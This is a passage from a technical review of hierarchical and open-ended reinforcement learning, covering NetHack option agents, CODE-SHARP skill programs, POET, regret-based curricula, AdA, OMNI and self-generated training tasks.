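Here the R terms are the option's own rewards, s′ is the state in which it hands over control, and V is the current estimate of the option's value from that state. An option's learning target therefore doesn't depend on which option runs next. The rest of the hierarchy affects only the situations in which the option is trained.

For the main test, Henaff and colleagues used NetHack's score as the task reward. One option earned rewards for raising the score and another for raising the character's health. They trained SOL for 30 billion steps and compared it with three other agents:

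- a flat agent that learned from the score;
- a flat agent that learned from both rewards, with the weights chosen by a search;
- a hierarchical agent that learned from the score alone.

SOL finished higher than the other three agents, which ended at a similar level, and it was still improving. The hierarchy and the health reward helped only in combination. Including the flat agent with both rewards makes this a fairer test than the theoretical comparisons.

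A smaller task shows why the combination might matter. The agent faces a horde of zombies too large to fight all at once, so it must sometimes retreat to a temple to heal, which takes dozens of steps and brings no reward. The other agents stalled at about five kills, while SOL kept improving. A constant reward for health discourages fighting, but a high-level policy can switch to pursuing health when the character needs it.

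Flat agents did better in mazes, and with enough training they solved every maze in a standard set. Henaff and colleagues therefore designed a harder maze shaped like a G. The agent starts close to the goal but behind a wall, so it must first move away from the goal to reach it. SOL succeeded about 70% of the time, and the other agents never did. Enough training can remove the need for hierarchy on some tasks, but not on those where following the reward leads the agent the wrong way.

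Another experiment tested SOL without handwritten option rewards. A classifier predicts from the game state which option is running, and most options earn rewards for being easy to recognise. One option still pursues the task reward. On the zombie task and another small one, the agent learned more slowly than with handwritten rewards but ended at a similar level. This is some evidence that an agent can find its own options without losing much final performance, at least on small tasks.

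SOL's high-level policy can pursue only one reward at a time. Matthews and colleagues removed this restriction in Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces (HBS), where the high-level policy mixes five rewards: for revealing new parts of the map, returning to a shallower level, improving armour, eating, and gaining experience. The character can therefore look for food while it explores. The high-level policy gives each reward one of three weights, which allows 243 settings, some of them equivalent, and a single low-level policy takes the weights as input. In Fruit and Lazaric's split of regret, the wider range of behaviours should reduce the part that comes from options being unable to express the best policy.

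Matthews and colleagues trained their agents for 40 billion steps and used the map reward as the task reward. They avoided the score because an agent can raise it forever by killing weak monsters on the first level. For the same reason, SOL's higher score is an uncertain sign of progress through the game. HBS at first learned more slowly than the flat agent and SOL, but it overtook them after about 5 billion steps and finished higher. It found the entrance to Sokoban, a side branch that requires going back up a staircase, about twice as often as the next best agent.

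The slow start goes against Klissarov and colleagues' expectation that hierarchical agents will learn from less data. HBS's current performance passed the others' only at 5 billion steps, and its total reward took longer to catch up because it had to make up for what it had already missed. If a new goal arrived every billion steps and the agent started from scratch each time, it would never overtake the others. It would need skills that carry over to the next goal, which this experiment didn't test.

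The flat agent might also have done better with more tuning. Matthews and colleagues tried each of its extra rewards separately and then all of them together, because a full search over the reward weights would have required 81 combinations with five runs each.

### The discount-factor test

Matthews and colleagues then investigated why HBS did better. One common explanation is that a high-level policy makes fewer decisions and can therefore plan further ahead. They tested this by changing the discount factor γ, which controls how much distant rewards count. An agent looks ahead roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps, which is 100 steps for γ = 0.99, 1,000 for 0.999 and 2,000 for 0.9995.

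A flat agent improved as its discount factor γ rose to 0.9995 and then collapsed at higher values, which suggests that looking ahead is useful in NetHack. For HBS, changing the high-level policy's γ while keeping the low-level policy's at 0.999 made little difference. Even with a high-level γ close to 0.99, HBS outperformed the flat agent at 0.9995. This suggests that long-range planning at the upper level does not explain most of HBS's advantage. Each agent in this test trained for 8 billion steps.

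Matthews and colleagues suggest that HBS explores better because its high-level policy keeps adjusting the mixture of rewards during the game. Adding rewards generally improved HBS but not SOL.

The argument for exploration depends on ruling out other explanations, though. The low-level policy still had a horizon of about 1,000 steps, so the test doesn't rule out a benefit from planning at that level. Their version of NetHack also lets short command sequences cover long stretches of time, such as resting for 99 turns, which reduces the need for long-range credit assignment. The experiments didn't include a shadow agent to check whether a flat policy could learn from HBS's experience. Still, the conclusion agrees with what Nachum and colleagues found on a very different problem.

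Both NetHack studies use a task reward that stays fixed while the dungeon changes from game to game. People wrote the rewards for the options, except in SOL's small test with learned rewards. The studies therefore support the premise that options can make learning easier, but they don't show that options make later goals easier to learn.

Testing on a single task may also understate the value of hierarchy. *Hierarchy through Composition with Linearly Solvable Markov Decision Processes* (2016) analyses a case with N tasks in which a flat learner needs effort proportional to N² to learn them all, while a hierarchical learner needs less because it reuses parts of its solutions. For any one task, the flat learner needs effort proportional only to N, and the advantage disappears.

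### Several tasks at once

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in Complex 3D Environments* (2023) compares a hierarchical agent, trained on eight difficult exploration tasks together, with a flat agent that uses almost the same learning algorithm. The hierarchical agent was competitive with the flat one on average, but which agent learned faster or performed better at the end of training depended on the task.

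The agent in *Hierarchical reinforcement learning with natural language subgoals* (2023) had a clearer advantage over a flat agent. Its high-level policy issues an instruction in words every eight steps, and a pretrained low-level policy carries it out. The flat agent used the same data, including expert actions, and also practised predicting the instructions. Both agents learned the simpler tasks, but only the hierarchical agent learned the harder ones. Since both had the same information, this is evidence that a flat agent can't always exploit structure as well as a hierarchical one.

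*Flattening Hierarchies with Policy Bootstrapping* (Zhou and Kao, 2025) presents a flat method that learns from a fixed dataset. It trains the policy for a distant goal using policies that aim for subgoals along the way. After training, a single policy chooses every action without subgoals. On a range of walking and object-handling tasks, the method matched or outperformed the leading methods for learning to reach goals from fixed data, including on long tasks where earlier methods failed. The adaptable agent AdA is also flat.

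Subgoals can therefore be useful in training even if the finished agent has no hierarchy. This weakens the premise that simpler methods are inadequate, particularly where plenty of data already exists. An agent in an open-ended setting would often have to collect that data itself, and the exploration results suggest that hierarchy helps most with this task.

### A learner that writes its own goals

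Of these experiments, *CODE-SHARP* comes closest to the setting Klissarov and colleagues have in mind. A language model keeps proposing skills, which become new goals for the agent, and each skill can build on earlier ones. The agent starts from scratch and receives rewards only for completing these skills.

Each skill is a short program with a test for success and an ordered list of conditions. Every condition names an earlier skill to use if it doesn't hold. The program for a stone pickaxe, for example, checks for wood, then stone, then a nearby table. Suppose the agent has wood but no stone:

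1. The stone condition fails, so the program calls the skill for mining stone.
2. That skill requires a wooden pickaxe, which the agent doesn't have, so it calls the skill for making one.
3. The conditions for making a wooden pickaxe all hold, so this becomes the active skill.

The agent uses a single goal-conditioned network for all the skills. It receives the name of the active skill as input and earns a reward for completing it. The program checks which skill should be active at every step, so once the agent has a wooden pickaxe, mining stone becomes the active skill. If the agent already performs the earlier skills well, they bring it to a situation where only the last part is new.

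In each round, the language model proposes ten candidate skills and turns them into code. It then judges whether each one is correct, feasible and different from existing skills, and selects at most two. A copy of the agent practises these along with the existing skills, and a candidate joins the library only if its success rate rises by more than 0.05. This tests learning progress directly, so it rejects both skills the agent can't yet learn and skills the agent already succeeds at more than 95% of the time.

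The practice test adds to the training needed to discover skills. On Craftax-Classic, a fast version of Crafter, the agent's copy trains for four epochs in a round to test new skills, and the agent also trains for four. If the epochs are equally long, testing takes about as much practice as the agent's own learning. The language model also rewrites existing programs that often fail, for example by adding a missing prerequisite. Testing these revisions requires no further training, because they change only the order in which the agent uses its skills.

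*CODE-SHARP* compares its method with two others in which a language model also proposes goals. ELLM rewards the agent for doing what the model suggests in the current situation, and OMNI writes each task as a fixed sequence of results to achieve. The paper also tests *flat reward programs*, which list every step towards a goal in advance instead of calling earlier programs. The table gives the average success rate over each environment's test goals, with the median in brackets.

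| Environment | Test goals | Steps of practice | *CODE-SHARP* | Flat reward programs | ELLM | OMNI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Craftax-Classic | 22 | 100 million | 67% (95%) | 44% (39%) | 40% (8%) | 39% (16%) |
| XLand-MiniGrid | 20 | 100 million | 62% (79%) | 23% (6%) | 45% (30%) | 19% (2%) |
| AI2-THOR | 98 | 2.5 million | 56% (67%) | 44% (33%) | 22% (0%) | 20% (0%) |

XLand-MiniGrid is a grid world whose rules for combining objects change from one episode to the next, and AI2-THOR is a realistic simulation of a kitchen. *CODE-SHARP*'s lead is larger when measured by medians than by averages. On Craftax-Classic, its median is six times OMNI's, but its average is only 1.7 times ELLM's. Its advantage is greatest on goals with long chains of prerequisites. It made iron tools about 95% of the time and collected diamonds 16% of the time, while ELLM and OMNI never did either. But ELLM defeated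 zombies in 97% of attempts, compared with 14% for *CODE-SHARP*.

These comparisons don't isolate hierarchy, because the systems also practise different goals. The comparison with flat reward programs comes closer to isolating it, since they have the same names and success tests as the hierarchical ones. But the researchers ran the flat programs on the agent that had already trained with the hierarchical programs. The result therefore shows that hierarchical programs direct a trained agent better, not that an agent learns faster with them. They direct it better partly because they respond to each change in the situation, and partly because the language model makes fewer mistakes when it only has to name the immediate prerequisites. The flat programs still call learned skills, so the agent that runs them is not flat in the usual sense.

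### What the skills were worth later

A longer run gives better evidence about later goals. In the full version of Craftax, which adds dungeon levels, *CODE-SHARP* trained for 2 billion steps and discovered 90 skills on average. The agent then attempted four new tasks of up to 11 stages each, without further training. For each task, a language model wrote a program that called the existing skills.

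Its overall score, based on the success rates at each stage, was 50.5. An agent that trained for 2 billion steps on the game's own rewards, and then for another 100 million on each new task, scored 47.9. An agent that trained only on the new tasks scored 12.2. The agent trained with hierarchical reward programs scored 14.1 when it was run with the flat ones.

For the break-even sum, the two leading agents had the same amount of early practice, and the one with the skill library then needed 100 million fewer steps on each task. This supports the premise that options reduce the steps needed for later goals. However, some of this reduction came from the language model's help in planning each task, and the results varied by task. The agent with skills did better at crafting and in the first dungeon, while the other did better at navigation and in the mines. In all these trials, a minimum health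 level protected the agent from an early death.

Having the skill programs was not enough. The researchers repeated the training with the same library but changed how the agent practised:

| Method of practice | Score |
|---|---|
| Full method | 50.5 |
| Without favouring rare opportunities | 31.9 |
| Also without larger rewards for weak skills | 21.2 |
| Also with a fresh start for every skill | 13.5 |

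The full method favours skills that the agent can try now but rarely gets the chance to. Suppose a skill has two prerequisites, which the agent achieves 50% and 10% of the time. When both are met, the skill gets a weight of about 1/(0.5 × 0.1) = 20, while a skill whose only prerequisite is achieved 90% of the time gets about 1.1. The agent also normally continues from wherever it finished the last skill. Without these features, the method scored about the same as training only on the new tasks. This again suggests that the skills were valuable mainly for exploration, because the agent could use them to reach, and practise in, situations it would rarely find otherwise.

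The library also helped when the agent could keep practising. After 100 million steps of choosing its own goals on Craftax-Classic, the agent trained for another 200 million on diamonds and their prerequisites, and its success rate rose to 63%. SCALAR, another system with linked skills, had a reported success rate of 45% after a billion steps of training for diamonds. This suggests that skills learned without a target can later help an agent reach one. Both systems are hierarchical, so the comparison doesn't show whether hierarchical agents do better than flat ones.

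Discovery required less experience partly because the language model had so much information, including the source code of Craftax-Classic. In a separate comparison using a smaller language model, average success was 73% with the code and 62% without it. Without the code, the smaller model relied on recipes from Minecraft, which differ from Craftax's, and never wrote working skills for making iron tools or mining diamonds. In an environment unlike anything in the model's training data, an agent would probably need much more experience for discovery.

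### Options inside a pretrained model

Another possibility is that a pretrained model already contains useful options. Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, trained networks to predict the next action of expert agents that had to visit coloured squares in a given order, either in a grid world or as a simulated four-legged robot. The data contained no rewards or goal labels, but the researchers could partly read the current goal from the grid-world network's internal activity. They could also make either network head for a chosen square by changing its internal activity.

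They then trained a second network, the *metacontroller*, to find such changes without labels. It chooses a code z that steers the first network, and a switch β determines when to replace it:

zₜ = βₜ z̃ₜ + (1 − βₜ) zₜ₋₁

Here z̃ₜ is a newly proposed code. When β is near 0, the old code stays in place, and when β is near 1, the new code replaces it. The metacontroller received no signal about when the experts changed goals, but its switches matched those moments almost perfectly. Each code therefore behaves like an option, with the switch as its termination condition. The method worked only if the first network stayed fixed while the metacontroller learned.

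The final step was reinforcement learning on the codes instead of on individual actions. In the grid world, the pretraining tasks each combined three of four subgoals, with some repeats. The test task required six subgoals in a row and gave a reward only at the end. None of its transitions between subgoals had occurred in pretraining. The pretrained network completed the sequence about once in a million attempts when it chose actions one at a time, which was too rare to learn from. An agent that could reach every subgoal reliably and picked among the four at random would succeed about once in 4,096 attempts.

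Kobayashi and colleagues' method reached a high success rate in both environments. An earlier hierarchical method and ordinary reinforcement learning on the same pretrained network both still failed after a million episodes. These results support the premises that an agent can find reusable parts in existing data and that these parts reduce the training needed to reach a later goal.

The most informative comparison was with a metacontroller that picked a new code at every step. It also started with a fairly high success rate, so it was exploring well, but it failed to improve. Kobayashi and colleagues conclude that keeping a code for many steps also makes it easier to learn which choices led to success. Exploration may therefore not be the only benefit of hierarchy, although Nachum and colleagues found that it accounted for most of the benefit. The results may differ because Kobayashi and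 colleagues gave a reward only after a complete sequence.

The test conditions favoured hierarchy because each environment had one new task, built entirely from subgoals the network had already seen, and the expert data was provided. In the grid world, training the metacontroller took 64,000 updates on batches of 512 sequences, or about 33 million sequences. That is a lot of discovery training for one later goal, though it might be reasonable for thousands.

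### How much the goals have in common

If Klissarov and colleagues are right, the advantage of hierarchy should grow as goals share more structure. Testing this would require an experiment that varies only how much structure the goals share. *LISA* (2022) includes something close to such an experiment, using skills learned from demonstrations in a grid world with written instructions. The agent first learned to go to objects, and then had to make several such trips in sequence. Its original skills worked about as well when frozen as when they kept learning. In a second transfer, to a less similar task, the frozen skills did slightly worse. This fits the prediction, but the effect was small and the tasks may also have differed in difficulty.

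A study of people varied the overlap more directly. *Leveraging Speech to Identify Signatures of Insight and Transfer in Problem Solving* (2026) reports that when successive puzzles had the same structure, the estimated chance of solving one rose from 0.32 on the first to 0.75 on the fifth. When the structure changed each time, the chance stayed between 0.32 and 0.39. Shared structure helped, but the result doesn't show whether people stored what they had learned as anything like an option.

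The kind of overlap between goals matters too. *When Does a Skill Add Value?* (2026) gives the example of a calculator skill that may help with converting a medical quantity to other units but not with defining it. A learner that judges overlap by how similar two goals sound could therefore overestimate the benefit of reusing a skill.

Even when goals share the right parts, a learner may not be able to combine those parts. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) tested language models on operations on five data structures, such as arrays and heaps. Practice on single operations often improved performance on those operations, but didn't reliably help with sequences in which each result fed into the next. In the break-even sum, the amount of learning a later goal needs, h, must therefore include learning to combine options as well as choose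 among them.

*Benchmarking World Models for Continual Learning on Compositional Tasks* (2026) offers a way to separate some of these effects, although it tests models that predict the results of actions rather than hierarchical agents. Each series of simulated robot tasks ends with a task that recombines elements of the earlier ones. Some series recombine movements, such as reaching and grasping, while the objects stay the same. Others keep the movement the same and change the objects' appearance, or change both. Testing hierarchical and flat agents on similar series could show whether options help mainly when goals share movements, or also when they share only what the agent sees.

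## Where an endless supply of goals could come from

A hierarchical learner can spread the effort of discovering skills over many goals only if something keeps supplying goals. In most experiments so far, the goals came from a list that researchers wrote or a game that they chose. Several methods automate the supply, but most have either levelled off or not run long enough to show whether they would. A useful source must keep producing novel goals that are within the learner's reach and share enough structure for old skills to help.

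### Environments that evolve with their agents

Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, introduced an algorithm that invents obstacle courses while it trains agents to cross them. The agents are simulated two-legged walkers that earn reward for moving quickly from left to right. POET starts with flat ground and one untrained walker, then builds up a population of courses, each with its own walker, by repeating three steps:

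1. It makes new courses by randomly altering those whose walkers already do well. It discards any that are too easy or too hard for the current walkers, and keeps the ones that differ most from earlier courses.
2. It trains each walker on its own course.
3. From time to time, it tries walkers on one another's courses. If a visitor outperforms the resident, immediately or after one training step, a copy of the visitor takes over.

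The filter in the first step accepts courses that no walker can cross yet, if they look learnable. An earlier algorithm kept only mazes that some current agent could solve. Wang and colleagues point out that its mazes could therefore get harder only by drift.

The transfers in the third step are evidence that the courses share structure. *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) trained new walkers directly on courses that POET had solved, using the same amount of computation. Direct training solved courses from early in a run but none from late in one. A curriculum that raised the terrain from flat to its final shape in 50 small steps also did much worse than POET on the harder courses. The comparison somewhat favours POET, because it includes only courses that POET had solved. Still, walkers evidently learned things on one course that made another learnable. They passed on this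 knowledge as whole policies, without options, and each walker remained a specialist.

The original version of POET described each course with a few numbers, such as stump height and gap width. Wang and colleagues counted the new courses that were neither too easy nor too hard for any walker so far and that POET eventually solved. The count stopped rising after about 20,000 rounds, when POET had nearly run out of different courses it could describe.

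Enhanced POET draws the ground with a small neural network, which takes a horizontal position and returns a height. Random changes can add parts to the network, so the terrain can become increasingly detailed. These courses have no list of stumps and gaps to compare, so Enhanced POET uses a new measure of novelty based on how the walkers rank on each course. A course that changes the ranking probably poses a new kind of challenge. For example, a walker that keeps one leg raised comes last on flat ground, where the habit wastes energy, but first among high stumps.

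With these changes, the count kept rising for all 60,000 rounds, which took 12 days on 750 processor cores. It rose slightly more slowly after 30,000 rounds because harder courses took longer to learn. Wang and colleagues still expect it to level off once no new course remains that this walker could physically cross. They attribute this limit to the obstacle courses and consider the algorithm itself arguably unbounded.

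### Curricula based on regret

*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) named the general problem unsupervised environment design. A person supplies an environment with free parameters, such as the positions of walls in a maze, and an algorithm sets them to suit the learner. Random settings seldom produce a real maze, and an adversary that only tries to lower the learner's reward will wall off the goal.

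Dennis and colleagues' method, PAIRED, looks for high *regret* instead. Here, regret is the gap between the best possible return in one environment and the return the learner gets there, rather than the total reward lost during learning. Since the best possible return is usually unknown, PAIRED trains a second agent, the antagonist, and estimates

regret ≈ antagonist's best return − learner's average return

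The antagonist and the generator are both trained to increase this quantity, while the learner is trained to reduce it. In this invented example, each agent makes several attempts, and each success gives a reward of 1.

| Environment | Antagonist's best | Learner's average | Estimated regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze with no route to the goal | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Empty room | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Maze with a few walls | 1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
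| Guessing a coin toss | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The generator gains nothing from impossible mazes or from rooms the learner has mastered. Once the learner can handle a few walls, the generator has to find something harder. But the regret estimate is wrong for a coin toss. Nobody can do better than 50% on average, so the true regret is zero, but the estimate will nearly always be higher because the antagonist's best attempt will be a lucky one.

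Researchers have since worked on better estimates. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) cites evidence that two common estimates of regret correlate poorly with learnability. It instead scores an environment by p(1 − p), where p is the learner's success rate, although a task decided by a fair coin toss also gets the highest score and can't be learned. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) found in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* that existing estimates miss challenging environments, and more so as environments grow. Their method, which gives the generator more frequent feedback and uses a new estimate of regret, has its greatest advantage in large environments. *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (2025) extends the approach to pairs of tasks and levels.

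These methods help keep goals learnable, but the free parameters still determine which environments can ever appear.

### AdA and its plateau

DeepMind tried this approach on a much larger scale in XLand, a simulated three-dimensional world. In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021), the training tasks changed in response to the agent's behaviour, and each generation of agents learned partly by imitating the best agent of the previous one. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) added rules that change what objects do and trained an agent called AdA. For example, a rule might replace a yellow sphere and a black cube with a purple cube when they come close together. Some rules may be hidden, so AdA has to experiment to discover them.

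AdA gets several trials at each task. Its network weights stay fixed after training, but it can remember and use what it found out in earlier trials. On 30 hand-designed tasks, AdA improved from trial to trial about as quickly as people did. A curriculum that favoured tasks with high estimated regret worked much better than choosing tasks at random.

XLand tasks share much of their structure, including how objects move and the need to test which ones combine. AdA exploits this without a hierarchy, using a Transformer conditioned on recent experience to choose one action at a time. This is some of the best evidence against the premise that no method simpler than hierarchy can exploit shared structure.

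The rules of XLand allow more than 10⁴⁰ tasks, and the researchers built a pool of 25 billion by combining 50,000 worlds with 500,000 games. Yet AdA's novelty to a human observer began to level off after about a month of training, according to *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*.

AdA can't have run out of tasks. It trained for 100 billion steps, and each trial lasted at least 75 steps, so it had at most 1.3 billion trials. Even if every trial had used a different task, AdA would have practised only about 5% of the pool. The remaining tasks were new, but most of them presumably required little that AdA had not already learned.

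Hughes and colleagues attribute the plateau to the limited richness of the tasks and the limited size of AdA's network. The original experiments support both explanations. Enlarging the pool from 200 million tasks to 25 billion raised performance, especially for the larger of two networks. In another comparison, a larger network helped less when the tasks were simple. More tasks of the same kind would probably not have delayed the plateau for long.

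### Foundation models as judges of what is interesting

Learning progress can steer a learner towards goals it is improving at, but those goals may be trivial. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an agent that keeps rearranging silverware in slightly new ways. To avoid this, *OMNI* uses a language model trained on human writing to predict which tasks people would find interesting, given what the agent can already do. The agent chooses tasks by learning progress, but any task the model labels boring gets a thousandth of its usual weight.

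They tested this on a version of Crafter in which the agent doesn't need to survive. They kept the 15 ordinary tasks and added 90 repetitive ones (such as collecting two pieces of wood, then three) and 1,023 that the agent always failed. The table shows how many tasks the agent could complete at least 20% of the time after 100 million steps.

| How the agent chose tasks | Ordinary and repetitive tasks learned (of 105) | Ordinary tasks learned (of 15) |
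|---|---|---|
| At random | 4 | 3 |
| By learning progress | 55 | 9 |
| By learning progress and interest | 82 | 14 |

The agent that mostly ignored the repetitive tasks also learned more of them, which makes sense if they share nearly all their structure with the ordinary tasks. Collecting five pieces of wood, for example, takes the same skill as collecting one. But the researchers had decided beforehand which tasks were interesting, so the model mainly had to recognise repetition. And because the model chose from a fixed list, the experiment can't show whether new goals would keep coming.

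In a second experiment, set in a simulated kitchen, the language model GPT-4 proposed the tasks itself and wrote code to check whether the agent had completed them. The agent learned more tasks than it did with randomly generated ones. The list of tasks could grow without limit, but all of them were things to do in one kitchen.

*OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) uses language models to write both new tasks and their environments. The system keeps an archive of tasks that agents have learned or failed to learn. A language model reads a few similar tasks from this archive and proposes a new one, such as crossing a bridge with moving segments. It then writes a program that builds the bridge, moves the segments, rewards progress and ends the attempt if the robot falls. The system rejects the task if it is too similar to earlier ones. Otherwise, an agent trains on it, starting from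 the policy for the most similar task already learned.

In one run, agents had learned to cross a bridge with gaps and another with moving segments. The system then generated a bridge with both, and an agent that started from the policy for moving segments learned to cross it. After an agent failed to push a box onto a moving platform, the system left pushing out of later platform tasks. This keeps tasks learnable, but the system could also keep leaving out a skill long after an agent has become able to learn it.

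The evidence for lasting novelty is limited. In the longest run, which covered 200 tasks, Faldor and colleagues trained no agents and assumed that every task was solvable. They trained agents in five short runs. In the one they describe in most detail, agents learned 16 tasks and failed six. The number of new, interesting and solved tasks kept rising for as long as the researchers had the resources to continue. But a foundation model judged which tasks were interesting, and the same kind of model had generated them. The program that checked for success agreed with human judges only 73% of the time.

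Faldor and colleagues say their system can't yet create every possible environment, because it writes tasks for only one physics simulator. They propose letting it write any code, including new simulators. Since Python can express any computation, this would in principle let the system create any environment a computer can simulate.

Later systems pursue parts of this programme. *CODE-SHARP* goes furthest towards hierarchy, because each skill its language model proposes can call earlier ones. *PlayTrain* (2026) uses JavaScript games written by language models, and *From Failures to Learnable Worlds* (2026) fits new environments to the current policy of an agent learning to navigate. *EnvDreamer* (2026) builds detailed scenes in a commercial game engine, with ovens that heat and containers that fill, and checks that the physics works and the scene is playable.

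*EnvDreamer* also divides each request into smaller tasks, such as walking to the kitchen or putting a pizza on a plate. These tasks look a lot like options, and many household goals would need the same ones. But a person writes each request, so *EnvDreamer* automates constructing goals more than inventing them.

### Models that write their own training problems

A language model can also set problems for itself. Suppose a model writes a programming exercise with tests, attempts it eight times, and passes three. The model can solve the exercise but not reliably, so training on the successful attempts may help. If all eight attempts pass or all eight fail, the model can discard the exercise and write another. *DéjàQ* (2026) applies an evolutionary process to self-generated problems, aiming to keep them diverse, learnable and verifiable. In *SPADE* (2026), the model generates whole environments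 as running programs and uses hints to estimate regret.

Problems written this way should share plenty of structure, since a technique for sorting a list is useful in many programs. They can also keep getting harder. The weak point is often how answers are checked. If the model writes a wrong test, training will reward wrong answers, and the error may spread into later problems. A proof checker or program interpreter reduces this risk, but only for problems it can check.

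Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, survey systems that use their own gains to produce further gains. They conclude that these systems can keep useful changes and sometimes improve how they make later ones, but that nobody has yet demonstrated unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement. They list the quality of feedback and the need for independent validation among the central constraints.

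An experiment at the company Induction Labs let a model choose its experience more freely. IBTimes UK's *David Li's AI Experiment Let the Model Choose What to Explore* (2026) reports that the model explored a computer terminal, where users type commands and read the results. Li's method reached up to five times more diverse states. The company used the experience to train a *world model*, which predicts how an environment will respond to actions. This stage used no human-supervised data. The resulting model outperformed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a terminal benchmark kept separate from the training data.

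A model's own exploration can therefore produce useful training data. A terminal is also a promising setting for learning skills, because people routinely combine short commands into longer ones. But a world model learns to predict what a command will do, which is different from being able to use the command to reach a goal. And a fivefold gain in diversity doesn't show that new kinds of states would keep appearing if the model explored for ten times as long.

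### Generated worlds

Some world models now generate environments that an agent can enter. *EchoWM* (2026) describes Google DeepMind's Genie 3 as able to generate varied scenes that a user can explore in real time. Google DeepMind has also placed SIMA 2, an agent that follows instructions in virtual worlds, in Genie 3 scenes. Nobody has to program the physics or the objects, so such a model can offer far more variety than XLand.

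Besides a scene, the agent needs a goal and a way to tell whether it has achieved it. Hughes and colleagues suggest combining world models with learned reward models that detect success from images and text. In 2024, Faldor and colleagues tried models that detect success from images but found them too inaccurate, so they used generated code instead. *EchoWM* notes another limitation, which is that most current world models mainly simulate what a scene looks like, often with controls designed for a particular domain. An agent can reuse a skill for opening doors only if doors keep responding to the same actions.

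In *Our Path to Superintelligence*, Odyssey, a company that builds world models, argues that replacing fixed games with learned environments would let agent and environment keep challenging each other and would lift the limit that a fixed game imposes. Its *Introducing PROWL* describes a first step, in which an agent searches for situations where the world model goes wrong, and those failures become new training data. After this training, a block that the agent places stays solid and in position, and waterfalls keep flowing instead of freezing.

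PROWL improves the world model by correcting it against the environment it imitates. As the model gets better, the agent should find fewer failures, and a perfect copy of a game would contain no more to learn than the game itself. To offer more than the game, the world model would have to generate situations that are both reliable and unlike those in its training data, and PROWL's results concern only reliability.

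### Other agents and the open web

Opponents are another source of new challenges, because they learn too. In self-play, the opponent is usually about as good as the learner, so the challenge stays within reach. All the games have the same rules, so much of what the learner knows carries over. But the learner and its opponents may cycle through the same strategies. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who learns to beat rock can lose to one who learns to beat paper, and so on. This can continue forever without either player acquiring a new skill.

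Wang and colleagues (2019) object more broadly that if the task never changes, competition can produce only better ways of doing that task. They doubt that beating opponents at Go would ever teach a program to write poetry. In Geb, for example, the creatures learned little besides chasing each other. A rich environment gives agents more to compete or cooperate over. In XLand, a version of AdA trained on cooperative tasks learned to divide the work with a partner, for example by passing objects over a wall. The AdA researchers suggest that worlds with several agents may be especially important because the complexity of such worlds has no fixed limit.

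The open web provides new tasks that no designer has to create. Hughes and colleagues recommend it as an environment because it keeps growing and its tasks matter to people. Tasks on different websites often involve the same steps, such as searching, comparing results and filling in forms, so a web agent could reuse a few skills widely. However, much of the novelty is superficial, since a new task such as booking a train to a different city may require no new skill.

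Real environments are also slow. *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* (2026) argues that the main obstacle is now the time and resources that interaction takes, rather than the learning algorithm. In machine learning engineering, a single action may be training a model, which can take days. In science, finding out whether an idea was right can take months. An agent that makes one attempt a day will make 365 in a year, while AdA needed 100 billion steps. The real world can keep supplying goals indefinitely, but an agent that learns by trial and error may get too few attempts to learn how to achieve them.

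### Whether richer environments would remove the plateau

Enhanced POET gives the clearest support for using richer environments. With a better way of describing terrain, it kept producing new courses for at least three times as long. In AdA, a larger pool of tasks improved performance, and larger networks helped more when the tasks were more complex. SPADE and OMNI-EPIC go further and describe environments with code instead of a list of parameters.

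The claim that any fixed generator must eventually run out of novel goals is too strong. It is true of a generator that draws from an unchanging distribution, for the same reason that television static is never novel. But if a generator remembers its earlier goals and responds to the learner, the distribution it draws from changes, even if the rule behind the goals stays the same. Zhu and Van Roy's endless row of switches, for example, is a fixed environment that an agent can keep learning about at a steady rate.

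In practice, something else in the system is usually finite. Enhanced POET's network can in theory generate any landscape, but the walker can cross only some of them. *OMNI-EPIC*'s robot has only six actions, including standing still. A system that could write any program could produce endless environments, but most arbitrary programs would be pointless or impossible as tasks. The system would then depend on a model to select the good ones, and that model's standard for what is interesting is learned from what people have already written. Faldor and colleagues think this standard may extend well beyond existing human writing as the archive grows, but they leave this for future research.

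Learning new goals can also become too slow before the goals run out. Enhanced POET slowed down while there were still new courses to find, because each new one took longer to learn. Reusable skills could help by reducing the practice that each new goal requires.

Removing every restriction on the generator could take away the structure that makes skills reusable. *OMNI-EPIC* uses the same robot body and physics in every task, which limits the range of tasks but lets a policy for crossing one bridge help with the next. If each new program could also change how objects fall or what the robot's controls do, the agent might have to relearn everything each time. A hierarchical learner would probably do best with a generator that keeps the body and physics fixed while varying the objects, the rules for combining them and the goals.

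## Whether a learner can keep adding skills without end

Even with an endless supply of suitable goals, a learner may stop acquiring skills. Learning a new skill can overwrite an old one. A network also has limited capacity, and it can become worse at learning after training for a long time. A hierarchical agent must also keep its options and its high-level policy working together while both are changing.

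### Forgetting

A neural network uses the same weights for many tasks, so correcting an error on a new task can worsen its performance on an old one. For example, suppose a network has three weights. Its output on task A is the sum of the first two, and its output on task B is the sum of the last two. The correct outputs are 2 for A and −1 for B, and the network has already learned A.

| Stage | Weights | Output on A (should be 2) | Output on B (should be −1) |
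|---|---|---|---|
| After learning A | 1, 1, 0 | 2 | 1 |
| After ordinary training on B | 1, 0, −1 | 1 | −1 |
| After training on B with the shared weight held still | 1, 1, −2 | 2 | −1 |

Ordinary training splits the correction equally between the two weights that B uses, one of which A also depends on. The same overlap makes transfer possible, because learning A would have helped with B if both tasks had required similar values for the shared weight. The case for hierarchy depends on goals sharing structure, but that shared structure also creates more opportunities for forgetting.

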